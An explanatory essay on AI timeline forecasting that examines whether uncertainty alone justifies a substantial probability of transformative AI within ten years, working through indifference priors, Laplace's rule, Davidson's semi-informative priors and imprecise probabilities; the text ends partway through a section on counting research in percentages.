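# Hidden Short-Timeline Assumptions in Arguments from Broad Uncertainty about AI

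## What is the argument from broad uncertainty, and what is it accused of hiding?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone, usually given as probabilities over years. The two most common milestones are artificial general intelligence (AGI) and transformative AI (TAI). AGI is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person can. TAI is AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. Some writers instead forecast superintelligence, which is AI that is far better than people at nearly everything.

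The argument from broad uncertainty is that nobody knows when transformative AI (TAI) will come, so everyone should give it a substantial probability of coming within about ten years. Critics answer that not knowing the date doesn't give you a probability for any particular decade. They think the probability comes from further assumptions, which the people using the argument have mostly left unstated.

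Authors set different thresholds, and a forecast means little until its threshold is clear. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* is about AI that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, sets the threshold at AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tracks the much narrower milestone of an "Automated Coder", which a leading AI company would rather keep than its human software engineers.

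### Reading a forecast

Most timelines peak early and then trail off through a long tail of later years, so a single number describes them badly. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay by Ord from early 2026, reproduces a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. It forecasts when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year, the mode, is 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median, the year by which arrival is as likely as not, is 2030. The 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Even Kokotajlo, one of the best-known proponents of short timelines, therefore puts a tenth of the probability more than two decades away.

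Medians can also mislead because some of them assume that the milestone will arrive. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests) gave an 80% chance that AI will outdo strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation this century. The median year, assuming this happens, was 2047. The chance of arrival by 2047 is therefore nearer 40% (half of 80%) than 50%.

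Many timelines rest on compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Numbers this large are easiest to compare in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so 10^26 FLOP is three orders of magnitude more than 10^23. Better algorithms also get more out of the same hardware, so forecasters multiply growth in compute by growth in algorithmic efficiency to get growth in effective compute. The same essay cites estimates that compute grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold. Effective compute therefore grows nearly elevenfold a year, slightly more than one order of magnitude.

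### The argument and its missing premise

Set out in steps, the argument looks like this:

1. Nobody can pin down when TAI will arrive.
2. Someone who cannot pin down a date should spread belief widely over the possible dates.
3. A wide spread puts substantial probability on the next ten years.
4. So TAI has a substantial probability of arriving within ten years.

Hardly anyone disputes that the date is unknown. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Given such disagreement, it seems sensible to spread belief across a wide range of dates, as Ord recommends.

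The trouble is in the third step. A spread has to be a spread over something, and it has to have ends. In the simplest case a forecaster gives TAI a probability *p* of turning up somewhere within a range of *N* equal units, and treats every unit alike. If the next ten years will use up *k* of those units, then

P(TAI within ten years) = *p* × *k* / *N*.

Saying "we do not know" does not determine the values of *p*, *k* or *N*. David Mathers, in the comments under *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, works an example with decades as the units. A 25% chance of AGI within a century, divided evenly over ten decades, gives the next decade 2.5%. If the same 25% is instead spread evenly over twenty orders of magnitude of training compute, and the industry will cross eight of them in the coming decade (the figures are only for illustration), that decade gets 25% × 8/20, or 10%. This is four times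 the first estimate, though the forecaster knows no more than before.

The formula also creates a problem for anyone who thinks humility favours early dates. If belief is spread evenly, a wider range lowers the probability for the next decade, because *N* grows while *k* stays the same. Great uncertainty gives a high near-term probability only if the coming years take up a large share of the range, and that claim about the world needs its own argument. So the argument needs another premise between its second and third steps, which is that belief should be spread over a particular quantity and range, and that the next ten years will cover a good part of that range.

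*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) shows how much depends on this premise. Its central probability of AGI by 2036 is 4% if an attempt at AGI means a calendar year, 8% if it means a fixed percentage increase in researcher-years, and 15% if it means a fixed percentage increase in compute. Other quantities would widen the gap much further. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Erdil pointed out that AI has automated only a tiny share of the economy, and that extrapolating this share would put large economic effects centuries away, a view he rejects. Tamay Besiroglu, the other guest, countered with the compute-centred picture, in which AI went through nine or ten orders of magnitude of compute in the past ten years.

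In an exchange from January 2026, two people supply the premise without naming it. Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, holds that reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years. A commenter who signs as fergusq also starts from ignorance but concludes that any given decade, out of all possible decades, has far less than a 1% chance. An even spread gives this result only if it covers more than a hundred decades or if superintelligence will quite probably never come. Chappell replies that superintelligence is likelier in decades that have already seen startling progress, and asks whether the present would make a list of the hundred greatest breakthrough periods in computer science before superintelligence. As a prior (the probabilities one holds before weighing the evidence in question), this is a spread over a hundred breakthrough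 periods, which gives the current one about 1%. The breakthrough period may well be a better unit than the decade, but the case for using it rests on recent events in AI, so the argument is no longer one from ignorance.

Scott Alexander describes the same error in the other camp in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He is replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had called existential risk from AI one distant possibility among many. Alexander imagines an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. Someone could list a hundred things the aliens might do, only one of which is killing everyone, and conclude that the danger is 1%. That follows only if the hundred scenarios are equally specific and equally likely, and nobody has shown that they are. Alexander objects to inferring "it will be fine" from "we have no idea", but his objection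 applies equally to anyone who divides the future into decades, or into powers of ten, and assumes that each division is equally likely.

### Too likely to ignore, or likely soon

"Substantial" is vague enough to cover two quite different conclusions. The modest one is that TAI within a decade or so is too likely to ignore. The strong one is that TAI is likely to come soon.

Most careful proponents defend the modest conclusion. Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2021 that the short history of AI and the rapid growth of investment mean that people "shouldn't be too surprised" by TAI soon. His own estimate, more than 10% by 2036, was somewhat above Davidson's best guess of 8% and also drew on other evidence, such as surveys of AI researchers. In Marginal Revolution's *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022), he describes priors like Davidson's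 as "basically about rebutting the idea that there's a giant burden of proof". Used defensively in this way, the priors remove an objection so that other evidence can be considered, but they don't settle the date.

The missing premise weakens the strong conclusion much more than the modest one. Chappell's threshold is 1% within five years. Davidson's lowest central figure, the 4% from counting calendar years, covers about sixteen years, or a little over 1% for five (setting aside the gap between AGI and superintelligence). The modest conclusion therefore barely meets its threshold even if the critic chooses among Davidson's three units. If the threshold is 10% by 2036, the conclusion depends on the choice of unit, because only compute gives a high enough figure. None of Davidson's units puts the probability of AGI by 2036 close to 50%. A forecast like Amodei's needs evidence that singles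 out the next few years, which uncertainty cannot provide.

Some critics of short timelines accept the modest conclusion. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, an essay that rejects most of the usual arguments for AGI soon, still gives AGI a 3% to 10% chance of arriving in the next ten to fifteen years, with a median around 2075 and a long tail. The essay calls these figures very rough and includes part of the near-term probability only in case its own model is wrong. Another critic, fergusq, grants 1% for the sake of argument but still opposes safety work, arguing that the field already has plenty of money and that nobody can usefully study a technology that does not exist. The modest conclusion is a claim about probability, so deciding what to do about it requires further premises about the stakes and about what would help.

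Writers easily move from one of these conclusions to the other. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) reports Ord's list of fourteen common mistakes, which includes errors in both directions. One is forecasting what AI "could" do as though it were what AI "will" do, and another is treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual.

### The charges

Critics have named five places where an assumption that favours early dates might get in.

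- The prior sits on compute. If belief is even across orders of magnitude, the years that cross the most of them get the most probability, and the researcher Carl Shulman infers from today's pace "a very elevated chance of AI per year".
- Compute passes for the input that limits progress. The essay *Views on when AGI comes* replies to Shulman that the inference is valid only if every needed input is growing, and that deep new ideas about intelligence are not growing nearly as fast.
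- A fast scenario gains credit because nobody has refuted it, although, as the same essay remarks, a bridge does not hold weight merely because nothing is stopping it.
- The milestone is low. Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk*, objects that a forecast can be right about when AI passes human level and still say nothing about when the dangers of superintelligence would appear.
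- The people who built the models already expected AI soon. *Beware of non evidence based argumentation*, a forum post from January 2026, finds "hidden, likely biased assumptions" in the model behind *AI 2027* and compares such models to the budgets that politicians draw up for railways they already want.

### Four questions for any such charge

Waiting to see what happens will not settle these disputes. Yarrow Bouchard, in the thread under Chappell's post, observes that if the next decade passes without AGI, someone who gave it 2%, 20% or even 60% can still maintain that the number was reasonable. One outcome is poor evidence about one probability. What critics can examine is how the forecaster got the number, and four questions help with that:

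1. Is the assumption unstated?
2. Does the conclusion depend on it?
3. Is it unjustified?
4. Does it push the date earlier?

Calling an assumption "hidden" means only that it is unstated, and a proponent can often concede this with little damage to the argument. The assumption may be true and easy to defend once stated. It may also make no difference, which can be tested by replacing it with a rival assumption and checking whether the conclusion still follows. The conclusion has to be specified, because spreading the uncertainty over calendar years instead of compute barely affects "too likely to ignore" but defeats "more than 10% by 2036".

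Stating an assumption does not justify it either. Davidson explains the choice of unit, publishes the results for each and calls many of the inputs highly subjective. It would be unfair to say that the report hides anything, but a reader who takes away only the 15% has still accepted the compute assumption. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Shulman discussed AI that helps to produce its own hardware and acknowledged that any other input AI turned out to need would eventually become a bottleneck. Because he stated that condition, the dispute is over whether such an input exists.

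A proponent may also accept a criticism but deny that much follows from it. In *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky agrees with sceptics that the discussion of these forecasts is too small, homogeneous and insular, but replies that there may be no time to wait for a mature field of experts, and that publishing the arguments is the best way to draw out anyone who can refute them. This is a reasonable case for acting before a consensus forms, but it gives no reason to think that an insular group's numbers are right.

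Critics should not take the direction of the error for granted, though they tend to. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Bio Anchors* estimated the compute needed for transformative AI by comparison with brains and evolution. Its forecast depended heavily on a figure for algorithmic progress that Cotra openly said had received little research. The figure was too low, as Astral Codex Ten recounts, and correcting it brings the forecast date closer.

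## Can ignorance alone give a probability for the next ten years?

To get a probability from *p* × *k* / *N*, a forecaster must first choose the units and the range. The principle of indifference seems to let them do this without any evidence. The economist John Maynard Keynes, who named the principle in 1921, said roughly that if you know of no reason to expect one alternative rather than another, you should give them equal probabilities. The principle works well when the alternatives are obvious. If a prize is behind one of three doors and you have no clue which, each door gets a probability of one third.

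Most questions don't come with a fixed list of alternatives. In *Problems for Probability*, the philosopher of science John Norton retells Keynes's example of a book whose cover you have not seen. The cover is either red or not red, and you have no reason to favour either, so red gets one half. The same reasoning gives one half to black and one half to blue, and the three probabilities add up to more than 1. Forecasts of TAI have the same weakness. If the alternatives are "within ten years" and "later", the next ten years get 50%. If they are "within ten years", "in the ten years after that" and "later still", the next ten years get 33%. The probability depends on the partition, which is how someone divides up the possibilities.

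Using the finest division available doesn't work for a continuous quantity, which has no finest division. Often, several quantities also describe the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* adapts an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. A factory makes cubes with sides up to one foot long. How likely is it that the next cube has a side of at most half a foot? An even spread over lengths gives 1/2. Cubes that size have faces of at most a quarter of a square foot, and an even spread over areas gives 1/4. They have volumes of at most an eighth of a cubic foot, and an even spread over volumes gives 1/8, although the information about the factory is the same in all three cases.

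Suppose a forecaster knows only that TAI is between 5 and 100 years away. If they spread probability evenly over the length of the wait, the probability that TAI arrives within ten years is 5/95, or about 5%. But the forecaster is equally ignorant of the speed of progress. If progress has a fixed distance to cover at a constant speed, the possible speeds run from 1% to 20% of the distance per year, and TAI arrives within ten years if the speed is at least 10%. Spreading probability evenly over speeds makes the probability of that 10/19, or about 53%. Both calculations use the same range of dates, but the second probability is ten times the first.

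The physicist Edwin Jaynes tried to rescue the principle by requiring that equivalent versions of a problem get the same probabilities. Here this requirement points to a log-uniform prior, which gives equal probability to each factor of ten (or two, or any other number) within the range. This prior puts 23% on the next ten years whether the forecaster starts from waits or from speeds. Jaynes's requirement can therefore settle the choice between two descriptions once someone has decided that they are equivalent, but the forecaster must still choose the range's limits of 5 and 100 years.

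### A future with no end date

Spreading probability evenly over future years requires a latest possible date. Without one, the total can't equal 1, because any equal probability above zero eventually adds up to more than 1, and zero for every year adds up to zero. The forecaster therefore has to pick a last year, and that choice determines the probability for the next ten years. An even spread over the next 100 years gives them 10%, over 1,000 years 1%, and over 10,000 years 0.1%. The widest of these ranges implies 99.9% confidence that TAI will not come within a decade, even though it seems to assume the least.

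A log-uniform prior needs two ends. If the wait is anywhere from 1 to 1,000 years, the range covers three factors of ten, and the first of them (1 to 10 years) gets a third of the probability. Raising the upper end to 10,000 years lowers this to 25%. Lowering the shortest possible wait from a year to a day raises it to 64%, because the range now includes many more short waits, each factor of ten counting as much as the step from 100 to 1,000 years. (Log-uniform priors over compute, which are more common in this debate, raise questions of their own.)

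Jaynes also proposed a more general rule, the principle of maximum entropy, under which a forecaster chooses the distribution with the most entropy that fits what they know. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For outcomes with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, it is −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ, which is zero when one outcome is certain and grows as the probability spreads. Over a finite list of outcomes, with no other information, the rule gives the even spread again. Over an endless list, no distribution has the most entropy until the forecaster adds a constraint, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no general theory of which one to add. If the constraint is the average wait, the probability of TAI in the next ten years is about 18% for an average of 50 years and 2% for an average of 500. But a forecaster who knows the average wait already knows a good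 deal about when TAI will come.

### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule that seems to avoid these choices by using the record so far. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) applies it to AGI by treating every year since the field began as an attempt and assuming that each attempt has the same unknown chance *q* of success. Before the first attempt, the rule spreads belief evenly over all values of *q* from 0 to 1.

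For a given *q*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *q*)^*n*. Averaged over all values of *q*, this comes to 1/(*n* + 1). By the same reasoning, the chance of *n* + *k* failures in a row is 1/(*n* + *k* + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that *k* more failures follow the *n* that have already happened, which is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *k* + 1). The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

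P(success within *k* years, after *n* failures) = *k* / (*n* + *k* + 1).

Under Laplace's rule of succession, the chance of success in the next year after *n* failed years is 1/(*n* + 2). Epoch AI reaches the same result by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. If we count 70 failed years since 1956, when AI research got its name and its first conference at Dartmouth College, the chance of success in the next ten years is 10/81, or about 12%.

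The same formula gives absurd results for the beginning of the record. The people at Dartmouth had no failures to count yet, so by this rule they should have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year, a 91% chance (10/11) within ten years, and an almost 99% chance by 2026. The rule spreads probability evenly over *q*, so *q* averages one half and the first attempt always gets even odds. Davidson, in a summary for Open Philanthropy, calls this the main problem with the rule and says that it inflates the forecast for 2036. If an attempt is a day instead of a year, the 50% applies to the first day.

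The length chosen for each attempt barely changes today's figure, because after 70 years the record outweighs the starting assumption (counting in days instead of years also gives about 12%). The start date still matters a great deal. Counting from 1945, when engineers built the first digital computers, gives 11%. Counting from around 2012, on the view that serious attempts began with the rise of deep learning, leaves only 14 failures and gives 40%. Davidson's fix replaces the 50% with a much lower figure drawn from the history of other ambitious technologies, so the forecast no longer relies on ignorance.

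Four forecasters who all say that they have no idea when TAI will come can therefore report the following (setting aside the difference between AGI and TAI):

| What the forecaster treats evenly | Probability for the next ten years |
|---|---|
| Years, over the next 100 | 10% |
| Factors of ten in the wait, from 1 to 1,000 years | 33% |
| The unknown yearly chance of success, after 70 failures | 12% |
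| Years, over a range that keeps widening | falls towards 0 |

Defenders of indifference reply that assigning unequal probabilities expresses knowledge the forecaster lacks. This is a fair defence once everyone has agreed on the list of alternatives, but it doesn't help anyone choose between rows of the table, because each row already assigns equal probabilities.

### Does humility favour late dates?

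In an invented dialogue in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues against people who think uncertainty should push a forecast later. His main target is *Bio Anchors*, whose forecast centred on about 2050. He declines to name a year but admits that he expects AGI well before then. A character called Humbali objects that this is arrogant.

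Humbali argues that someone who expects AGI before 2050 puts more probability on each of the coming years than *Bio Anchors* does. A more concentrated distribution has lower entropy, which Humbali equates with greater confidence. On this view, anyone who might be wrong should be less confident and so move towards higher entropy. The mere possibility of error should therefore move Yudkowsky's date later, towards 2050.

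Yudkowsky answers that the argument proves too much. A forecaster could reason that our species has existed for at least 50,000 years without building AGI, and will probably need about as long again. Laplace's rule gives this result, since after any period without an event it puts the median wait at about the length of that period. This distribution is far more spread out than the one in *Bio Anchors*, so Humbali has to call it humbler. But it also implies about a 99% chance that AGI won't arrive in the next thousand years, and Humbali admits that anyone who said this would sound wildly overconfident.

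Humbali then falls back on a median of about thirty years as the most uncertain view anyone could hold, arguing that a later median would mean claiming AGI probably won't come within thirty years, and an earlier one would mean claiming it probably will. This repeats the mistake about the book cover. Humbali has divided the future into "within thirty years" and "later" and assigned each a 50% probability. The same argument would support even odds if the dividing line were five years or three hundred.

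Yudkowsky says in the dialogue that he doesn't attribute this reasoning to *Bio Anchors*. He invites readers to refute Humbali themselves, and several commenters did. They pointed out that entropy also depends on the partition. An even spread over years has the most entropy if you count in years, and a log-uniform spread has the most if you count in factors of ten, so a forecaster can't "move towards maximum entropy" without first choosing a partition. They also noted that a forecast should already include the forecaster's doubts, and that remembering those doubts is not new evidence. A forecaster who discovers an actual mistake, however, should return to what they would have believed without it, which may be an earlier or a later date.

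A small calculation shows how this works. Let *m* be the probability from a forecaster's own model, *w* the chance that the model is worthless, and *f* the fallback, meaning the probability the forecaster would hold without the model. The humbler forecast is

(1 − *w*) × *m* + *w* × *f*.

Two forecasters both set *w* at 20%, but their models give probabilities of 50% and 5% for the next ten years. If both fall back on an even spread over a century (*f* = 10%), the first forecast drops to 42% and the second rises to 6%. With the log-uniform prior from the table (*f* = 33%), the forecasts become 47% and 11%. With an even spread over a thousand years (*f* = 1%), both fall, to 40% and 4%. The forecasters allow for the same chance of error each time, but a forecast rises if the fallback is above the model's probability and falls if it is below.

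### Does humility favour early dates?

This reply applies equally to people who use humility to argue for early dates. "You might be wrong, so give the next decade more probability" is Humbali's argument in the opposite direction. It works on someone whose model gives the next decade less probability than the fallback estimate does, and whoever makes the argument has to justify that fallback.

It also cannot support the strong conclusion, that TAI is likely to come soon. The formula takes a weighted average of *m* and *f*, so the result always lies between them. If neither the model nor the fallback makes TAI likely within ten years, doubting the model cannot raise the probability above 50%. A forecaster who is 90% sure of TAI within five years should usually become less sure after admitting that the model may be worthless, since few fallbacks are as high as 90%.

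The modest conclusion is easier to defend. Suppose a sceptic's model makes TAI within ten years practically impossible, but the sceptic allows a 10% chance that the model is worthless. If their fallback, the probability they would give without the model, is 10%, they should give the next ten years at least 1%. To stay far below that, they must either trust the model almost completely or have a very low fallback, such as the 0.1% that comes from spreading probability evenly over 10,000 years. The argument against such a low fallback, like Chappell's reply to fergusq, relies on recent progress in AI rather than on humility.

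Yudkowsky makes one correction for error: he moves dates somewhat later because events have tended to come more slowly than expected. As a teenager, for example, he owned a T-shirt spray-painted with "Singularity 2005". This adjustment has a direction because it is based on a record of past mistakes. The dialogue's point, in effect, is that worrying that one might be wrong is much easier than seeing in which direction.

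### A range instead of a single number

If ignorance does not determine a single probability, a forecaster could refuse to give one. Some philosophers propose imprecise probabilities, which represent a person's belief by a set of probability distributions. The forecaster reports the lowest and highest probability in the set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* explains the appeal with two coins. You have watched the first land a hundred times, about half of them heads, and you know nothing about the second. A forecaster who must give a single number would give both coins a 50% chance of heads, but one who can give a range could say exactly 50% for the first and anything from 0 to 100% for the second.

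Under the same proposal, a forecaster who cannot choose between waits and speeds can keep both distributions and report a range of 5% to 53%. Norton goes further and argues that probabilities cannot represent complete ignorance at all. He thinks someone completely ignorant should support every open possibility equally, including "one head" in two coin tosses and each of the two ways of getting one head. Probabilities cannot do this because the probability of "one head" has to be the sum of the probabilities of those two ways. Anthony DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, makes a general case for leaving some beliefs indeterminate, and warns that we might then have no idea how our decisions affect the long-term future.

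The first problem with ranges is that a forecaster who starts with everything from 0 to 100% can never narrow it. Each distribution in the set responds to new evidence, but those that began near 0 can stay near 0, those that began near 100% can stay near 100%, and the rest still fill the space between. A narrower range does change. Suppose it runs from 1% to 50%, and a new result is four times as likely if TAI is within ten years as it is otherwise. The range then becomes roughly 4% to 80%, which is wider than before (76 points instead of 49) even though the forecaster knows more. To learn anything, the forecaster has to rule out the extremes beforehand, and choosing where to stop is the same kind of choice as picking the ends of a prior.

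The larger problem comes when someone has to act. Suppose a safety programme costs $10 million and would prevent a loss of $100 million if TAI arrives within ten years. With a probability range of 1% to 33%, the expected loss without the programme is between $1 million and $33 million. Some distributions in the set favour paying for the programme and others don't, and the theory alone does not rank the two options. Defenders think this describes the situation accurately, since suspending judgement about the date should sometimes mean suspending judgement about what to do. But the funder still has to decide whether to pay for the programme.

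One cautious decision rule that can break the tie is to choose the option whose worst expected result is least bad. Under this rule the forecaster pays, because losing $10 million is better than losing $33 million. A forecaster with a single probability of 33% would do the same. The early end of the range therefore determines the decision without the forecaster having to argue for it. Yudkowsky avoids naming a year and recommends policies that would work with no more than two years' warning, but he concedes in the dialogue that plans and actions reveal implicit probabilities.

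Adam Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, argues that perfectly rational people would never have a range of probabilities for a claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version of the argument with a coin, which works equally well with TAI. Bet A loses $10 if TAI comes within ten years and wins $15 otherwise. Bet B wins $15 if TAI comes within ten years and loses $10 otherwise. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. For a person whose range runs from 0 to 100%, each bet has an expected value anywhere between −$10 and $15, so it seems permissible to refuse A and then to refuse B. That person has turned down a certain $5, which nobody with a single probability would do. Several philosophers replied that some decision rules for ranges do forbid refusing both bets, and Elga accepted this in a correction. Others object that those rules lead to strange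 choices in other cases, or that a problem with decisions doesn't show that the beliefs are wrong.

Climate policy has the same difficulty. Seamus Bradley, who defends imprecise probabilities and has applied them to climate decisions, describes the conclusions as "largely negative", because choosing under such severe uncertainty is bound to be hard. A range of probabilities settles a decision only when every distribution in the set favours the same choice. If the safety programme cost $500,000 instead of $10 million, it would be worth buying even at 1%, and the forecaster could leave the date open. At $10 million, the decision depends on whether the probability is above or below 10%, and the forecaster needs evidence about AI to know which.

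## How much does counting compute instead of years raise the probability?

In Davidson's central results, counting compute instead of years raises the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 15%. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard only how much work and computing went into AI each year and whether AGI exists yet. To count as AGI, a system must also cost no more than a person doing the same work. This person knows nothing about what AI systems can do, so their forecast depends heavily on what they count as an attempt to build AGI.

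### The four inputs

Davidson keeps the repeated trials of Laplace's rule but lets the forecaster choose four inputs: the probability of success on the first trial, the number of virtual successes, the start date and what counts as a trial.

The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the first attempt, which Laplace's rule sets at 1/2. Davidson's central value is 1/300 for a calendar year, which implies a 25% chance of AGI within the first century of trying and a 50% chance within 299 years. It comes from comparing AGI with four groups of cases. Scientific fields that set out to build something ambitious but feasible have often succeeded (Davidson's 11 examples took a median of 75 years), which suggests a value between 1/300 and 1/50. But if every transformative technology that researchers were pursuing in 2020 had such a high chance of success, we should expect an implausible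 number of revolutions per decade, so Davidson also sets a ceiling of about 1/100. Past technologies that transformed work suggest less than 1/130, and the rate at which mathematicians have settled notable conjectures suggests about 1/170. Davidson calls all these arguments fairly weak and favours a range from 1/1000 to 1/100.

The number of virtual successes, which generalises the imaginary success in Laplace's rule, sets how quickly failures lower the probability. If the first-trial probability is 1/*X* and there are *v* virtual successes, the chance that the next attempt succeeds after *n* failures is 1/(*X* + *n*/*v*). Someone who starts at 1/100 and sees 100 failures drops to 1/200 with one virtual success, to 1/1,100 with a tenth of one, and only to 1/110 with ten. Davidson finds the drops to 1/1,100 and 1/110 unreasonable and uses between a half and one virtual success. With a first-trial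 probability of 1/300, the choice within that range makes little difference, since the probability by 2036 is 3.6% with half a virtual success and 4.2% with one.

Davidson mostly counts failures from 1956. Counting from 2000 instead, roughly when computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable, raises the probability only from 4.2% to 4.8%.

The trial definition is the choice of what counts as one attempt. Davidson tries a calendar year, a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far, and a 1% increase in the compute used for the largest AI system so far.

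With one virtual success, the chance that the next attempt fails is (*X* + *n* − 1)/(*X* + *n*). Multiplying this by the corresponding fractions for later attempts cancels everything except the first numerator and the last denominator, so the chance that *m* more attempts all fail is (*X* + *n* − 1)/(*X* + *n* + *m* − 1). The chance of at least one success is therefore

P(success within *m* attempts, after *n* failures) = *m* / (*X* + *n* + *m* − 1).

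Setting *X* to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. With *X* = 300, 64 failed years by the end of 2020 and 16 more years until the end of 2036, the probability is 16/379, or 4.2%. Laplace's rule gives 20%.

The forecast is now several years old. For the ten years from the end of 2026, there are 70 past failures and 10 future attempts, so the probability is 10/379, or 2.6%. A first-trial probability of 1/100 raises it to 10/179, or 5.6%.

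### From years to researchers

When each trial is a 1% increase in researcher-years, the first-trial probability has to be set again. Davidson derives it from the calendar-year figure. The effective number of researchers in the United States grew by about 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014, and Davidson picks the new probability so that a field growing at this rate gets the same forecast as it did with calendar-year trials.

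AI has grown faster than that. The number of peer-reviewed papers rose by about 11% a year over two decades, and Davidson uses this as the growth rate of the research effort. A year of AI research then counts as roughly two and a half ordinary years, so the 64 past years become 160 failed attempts and the 16 future years become 40. The formula gives 40/499, or 8%, which matches Davidson's central result.

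Growth of this kind increases the number of past failures as well as future attempts, which limits how much it can raise the probability. If the field grows at the same steady rate before and after 2020, the probability by 2036 cannot exceed 16/80, or 20%, however high that rate is. A higher probability requires either growth that speeds up or a later start date, which discards many of the failures.

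### From researchers to compute

Converting to compute requires an exchange rate between compute and research. Davidson's central assumption is that doubling total researcher-years advances AI as much as doubling compute five times. This is based on an OpenAI analysis, which showed that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, 44-fold in seven years. That is equivalent to about five and a half doublings of compute, in a period when total researcher-years doubled about once.

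At this rate, a 23% increase in compute counts as one ordinary year of research. From the compute a dollar bought in 1956 to the compute used for GPT-3 in 2020, Davidson finds an increase of nearly 18 orders of magnitude, or about 193 failed attempts. For 2036, Davidson assumes that computing will be 100 times cheaper and that the largest training run will cost either $100 million or $100 billion. These forecasts add about 37 or 69 attempts, and the formula gives a probability of 7% or 12%.

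Their average is still only about 10%. Davidson reaches 15% by averaging this method with three others, which set the odds by comparing AI's compute with that of brains or evolution. Two of the four methods also start counting much later, when a training run first reaches 10^21 FLOP, an estimate of the computing a human brain does in two weeks. GPT-3 used only about 300 times that much, so these two methods count very few failures. The two methods that start in 1956 average about 11%, and the two that start later average about 20%. Roughly a third of the gap between 4% and 15% therefore comes from the later start date, and the rest from counting compute.

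The table gives Davidson's results for 2036 and an update for the ten years from the end of 2026. The update uses the formula above, Davidson's central first-trial probability and a 1956 start throughout. It assumes that research keeps growing by 11% a year, and that compute has grown 3.6-fold a year since 2020 and will keep growing at that rate.

| What counts as an attempt | By 2036, low | By 2036, central | By 2036, high | Ten years from the end of 2026 |
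|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 2.6% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 5% |
| 1% more compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 10% |

Counting compute still gives a probability about four times as high as counting years does, even without a late start date. But if training compute kept growing 3.6-fold a year for ten more years, the largest training runs would use more than 300,000 times as much compute as today's. Anyone who doubts this will happen should lower the 10%.

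Counting compute instead of years doesn't always raise the probability. If doubling researcher-years is worth ten doublings of compute and the largest run costs $100 million, Davidson's compute figure is 4.4%, almost the same as for calendar years. If doubling researcher-years is worth one doubling of compute and the largest run costs $100 billion, the figure is 22%. The exchange rate between researcher-years and compute therefore matters about as much as the decision to count compute, and its central value rests largely on one image-recognition test.

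### How three figures become 8%

Davidson gives each of the three units a weight of 30% and puts the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. With the rounded central figures, this gives

0.3 × 4% + 0.3 × 8% + 0.3 × 15% + 0.1 × 0% = 8.1%.

Davidson's full calculation also shifts weight away from models that predicted AGI before 2020, and uses a $1 billion training run as its central forecast. The result is 7.5%, which Davidson rounds to 8%.

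Compute accounts for 4.5 of the 8.1 percentage points. Putting the full 90% weight on calendar years lowers the probability to 3.6%, while putting it all on compute raises it to 13.5%. Dropping compute and splitting its weight between the other two units gives 5.4%. Davidson says the original weights are based on intuition.

With other inputs, the probability ranges from 1% to 18%. The low estimate uses a first-trial probability of 1/1000, no weight on compute and a 20% chance that AGI is impossible. The high estimate uses a first-trial probability of 1/100, a 10% weight on calendar years, mostly late start dates and a $100 billion training run. Changing only the first-trial probability moves the calendar-year result from 1.5% to 8.9%, a bigger change than switching from years to compute. Epoch AI likewise says the most important part of the framework is the comparison cases behind the first-trial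 probability, together with the upward adjustments from the other units.

It would also be wrong to quote the 8% as a current forecast, because five years have passed since Davidson's 2021 estimate. Davidson noted even then that readers might feel able to rule out AGI for those five years, and calculated that doing so would lower the central estimate for 2036 to 4.6%.

### Why count percentages?

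A forecaster could count each researcher-year as one attempt, instead of each 1% increase in the total. Davidson rejects this for two reasons. One comes from a standard economic model in which research raises the level of technology, *A*:

rate of increase of *A* = *δ* × *L* × *A*^*φ*.

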